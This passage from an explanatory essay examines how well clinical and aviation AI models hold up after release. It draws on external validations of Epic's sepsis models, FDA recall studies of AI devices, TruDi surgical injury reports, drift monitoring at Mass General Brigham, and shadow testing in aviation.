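Most of these experiments used vignettes, which let researchers control when the AI is wrong but leave out much of what doctors use to catch errors. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study could not examine the patient or ask about travel, medicines or earlier rashes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* adds that participants who are not told how a system was tested may assume somebody has already validated it. A doctor in a hospital might have colleagues who know the system's weaknesses.

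The AI also makes mistakes unusually often in these studies. Half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' study used the biased model. A doctor who uses a good AI scan reader for months may see hundreds of correct outputs for each serious mistake and gradually stop checking. But real consequences could make the same doctor more careful, so vignettes may overstate or understate how often people catch errors.

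A better test would take doctors who already use the same frozen model and randomly assign them to see the output alone, the output with an explanation, or the output with a tested confidence score. Researchers would follow the patients to establish which outputs were wrong, then compare how often each group accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Doctors would record their own diagnosis before seeing the output for only a random sample of patients, because asking every time would change the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe.

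Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors accept 30 per cent of wrong outputs when they see no explanation, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent when they see one. The researchers would need about 290 wrong outputs in each group. If the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each group needs about 5,900 cases, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

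Aviation researchers could run their version of the test in simulators, where they can insert errors without endangering anyone. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) already includes people in tests of AI agents. To test the runway camera, professional crews would fly many ordinary approaches with normal radio calls and workload, and the camera would occasionally raise a false alert or miss a vehicle. The researchers would compare crews who saw a plain alert with crews who also saw an explanation, counting missed vehicles and unnecessarily abandoned landings separately.

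## Does evidence gathered before release hold in use?

People often fail to catch a model's wrong outputs, so the number it produces in ordinary use matters. Developers estimate this number before release, and every approach that accepts opaque models relies partly on such estimates. Hospitals have now used learned models long enough for outsiders to check some of these estimates. They can do so through external validation, testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not help to develop it. Recalls and injury reports provide rougher evidence.

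### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

University of Michigan researchers then tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and in a summary, a co-author called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

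Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes for the whole stay, so they do not reliably show when sepsis began or whether a warning came in time.

The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the order raises the model's score at one o'clock, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at three. The model would appear to give two hours' warning, but the doctor had suspected sepsis an hour before the score rose. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the model had learned partly from what doctors did.

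Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which the pneumonia researchers had chosen because they could read and repair it, so opacity in the usual sense was not the problem. But the model was proprietary, and Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes too.

The model's AUC was above 0.63 in some external validations and below it in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have learned from any one of these studies how well the model worked on its own patients.

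### The updated model at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and lets each health system adjust the model to its own past patients. In its own tests at three sites, Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that were already using it.

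| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's claim held up well this time, with one site just below the reported range and two above it. The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement doesn't show that less readable models predict sepsis better, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and every site had tuned the new version on local records.

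A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had more false alarms.

Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who had met the sepsis criteria by then. If these patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases at that threshold.

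False alarms are still common because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and most patients never develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make each one more accurate.

The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, a common gap. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* finds that nearly all AI devices cleared by the FDA have no linked study that followed patients forward to see whether they did better.

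### Recalls of AI devices

Recall records cover many more products than external validation does, but in less detail. A recall can mean correcting a product as well as taking it off the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delayed or lost functions. Most of the rest were for physical or biochemical hazards.

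About 43 per cent of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. This share measures how early recalls happen, not how often. Only about 3.4 per cent of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. The share also makes early recalls look more typical than they are, because many AI devices are new and one cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

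Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

Later work found a weaker link between reported clinical studies and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8 per cent for those without one. But after adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7 per cent chance of recall in its first year with a study and 4.9 per cent without one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them.

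Hardware may explain part of the difference. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. A reported study may also be weak evidence. Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four came with details of its design, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

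It is also unclear how many recalls were related to learning. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the recorded causes of 162 recalls. Companies blamed software design for 42 per cent and were still investigating another 23 per cent. "Software design" could mean a network trained on the wrong patients or an ordinary bug in the program that displays its output. These studies are a good reason to ask for clinical testing before release, but they can't show how often a learned model failed, partly because a company may fix a faulty model in a routine update that nobody labels a recall.

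### Injuries reported after sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters investigated what followed, and Tuoi Tre News republished the report as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

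Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for an instrument. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

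None of this establishes that the AI caused an injury. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, and Acclarent denies them. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

The rise in reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used the system. If surgeons used it in about twelve times as many operations after the change as before, the number of reports per operation would not have risen. Publicity about AI could also have made people more likely to report a problem.

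The reported fault does not clearly match the learned component's task either. Acclarent said that the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest path between two points. A wrong instrument position could come from the tracking equipment or from a poor match between the patient's head and the scan. To find the cause, investigators would need recordings of what the system measured and displayed, and evidence of where the instrument was.

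Incident reports can misidentify the cause of a problem. In a less serious case, the FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others involved the display of data. This is the manufacturer's own judgement, and Medtronic declined to explain every incident fully.

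### How a hospital can detect drift

A model can get worse without any single failure serious enough to report. Engineers call this drift. A hospital can look for drift in the inputs, for example by checking whether a laboratory has started reporting results in different units, or in the outputs, by counting how many patients the model flags each week. Neither check shows whether the predictions are still right, so the hospital also has to compare them with patients' outcomes.

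Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, did this with the second Epic model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024 it scored patients every 15 minutes, with the scores hidden from doctors and nurses. The researchers calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift.

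The study included 5,832 sepsis cases over 24 weeks, or about 243 a week, and the overall AUC was 0.89. With that many cases, chance could move the weekly AUC up or down by about 0.03. A fall to 0.80 would be noticeable quickly, but a fall to 0.88 would take much longer to confirm. The health system's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small hospitals in remote areas, had only about four cases a week between them. Their weekly AUC could swing by 0.2, so they would have to combine months of data or rely on results from larger hospitals.

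The hospital also has to decide who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same visits.

| Definition used for | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research (Sepsis-3) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital that switched definitions halfway through the year could mistake the change for drift.

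Once doctors can see the alerts, their response changes the outcomes used to check the model. Under the research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if they have organ damage and doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients and 200 of them have sepsis. The alerts prompt doctors to test and treat 50 others whose organs are failing for a different reason, and these now count as sepsis cases too. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20 to 25 per cent because doctors acted on false alarms. Early treatment can have the opposite effect. If it prevents organ damage in 40 of the 200 real cases, those patients never meet the definition, and their alerts count as false alarms.

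Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback could have inflated their results and say that the problem has no standard solution. They found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the sites adopted the new model, and the sites had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, though opposing effects could have left the overall rate unchanged.

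Some outcomes are never recorded. If neither the model nor the doctors recognise an infection and the patient goes home, the record may never show the mistake. Other outcomes arrive late, like the interval cancers in MASAI, which took up to two years to appear. A model that reads scans could drift for most of that time before the hospital had enough results to notice.

A hospital can reduce these problems by asking doctors to review a random sample of records without seeing the model's scores. The sample must include patients the model did not flag, since it may have missed some cases among them. This review is slow and expensive, and regulators may have less capacity to check it. Tuoi Tre News reports that an FDA unit whose scientists tested medical AI, including for deterioration over time, lost about 15 of its 40 staff in early 2025.

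### What aviation's short record can show

Learned components have seen much less service in aviation, which is one reason EASA keeps them out of the most critical functions. The projects that have made progress with regulators, such as Collins's cruise-level adviser, give pilots information rather than control the aircraft.

A few years without an accident would be weak evidence that such components are safe. Suppose 100 aircraft carry one, each flies 3,000 hours a year, and nobody reports a failure in two years. After those 600,000 hours, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 in a million hours. That upper bound is within aviation's usual limit for major failures, 1 in 100,000 hours, but it is 5,000 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

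Even that figure is valid only if someone notices and reports every failure. If the cruise-level adviser recommends a poor altitude, the crew may ignore the advice or burn a little more fuel without reporting it. A lack of data is therefore not evidence of safety or of hidden danger.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that manufacturers should demonstrate safety before broad use instead of leaving investigators to find problems after accidents. Shadow operations are one way to gather realistic evidence first. The crew does not see the system's output, just as doctors did not see the scores at Mass General Brigham, so the output cannot distort the record by changing what the crew does.

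This works best when the system's output can be checked independently on every flight. An airline could compare each recommendation from the cruise-level adviser with the old algorithm's. It could check the runway camera at airports where ground radar tracks vehicles. Suppose it records 100,000 landings, and a vehicle is on the runway ahead in 20 of them. If the camera detects all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The airline could add recordings of inspection vehicles from aircraft waiting to take off, but these would show the vehicles from a different angle and distance than during landing.

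Shadow operations also cannot fully test a system that steers. The aircraft follows the pilots' decisions, so the learned controller does not receive the inputs that its own decisions would have led to. As with ACAS Xu, sensible individual outputs would not prove that a whole flight was safe. Engineers would also have to use simulation or flights in which a pilot or a verified fallback could take over.

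### Which failures the proposed safeguards could have caught

Inspecting the first Epic model would probably have revealed that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who saw this could have asked whether the model was detecting sepsis or just a colleague's suspicion of it. A good learning process could also have caught the problem if reviewers had checked whether each input would be available before doctors began treatment. A runtime monitor would have been little help, because an antibiotic order is a normal input.

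Because hospitals differ, models need local testing. An explanation of one patient's score can't show that 14 is a sensible alarm threshold in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Monitoring the number of alerts could sometimes reveal a bad threshold, as with the X-ray network that flagged oedema far less often at Stanford than at the NIH, but it would not show how much of the difference came from the patients and how much from the model.

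Epic's advice to hospitals about the first hour, to disregard scores that lack an important input, works like a runtime monitor. This avoids unreliable predictions but leaves some patients without any warning. A hospital could recover some of those warnings by doing blood counts sooner, which no change to the model would achieve.

For TruDi, the answer depends on a cause nobody has established. If the system did show instruments in the wrong place, an explanation of how it had labelled the anatomy would not have corrected the position, but an independent check might have. For example, the surgeon could touch a bony landmark with the instrument, and the software could stop displaying positions if the landmark appeared in the wrong place.

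Many recalls had causes that none of these safeguards addresses, such as faulty hardware. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12 of the 43 recalled products also had reports of problems with how people used them. Developers could find some of these problems before release by watching clinicians use the device during ordinary work, which a test on stored images does not require.
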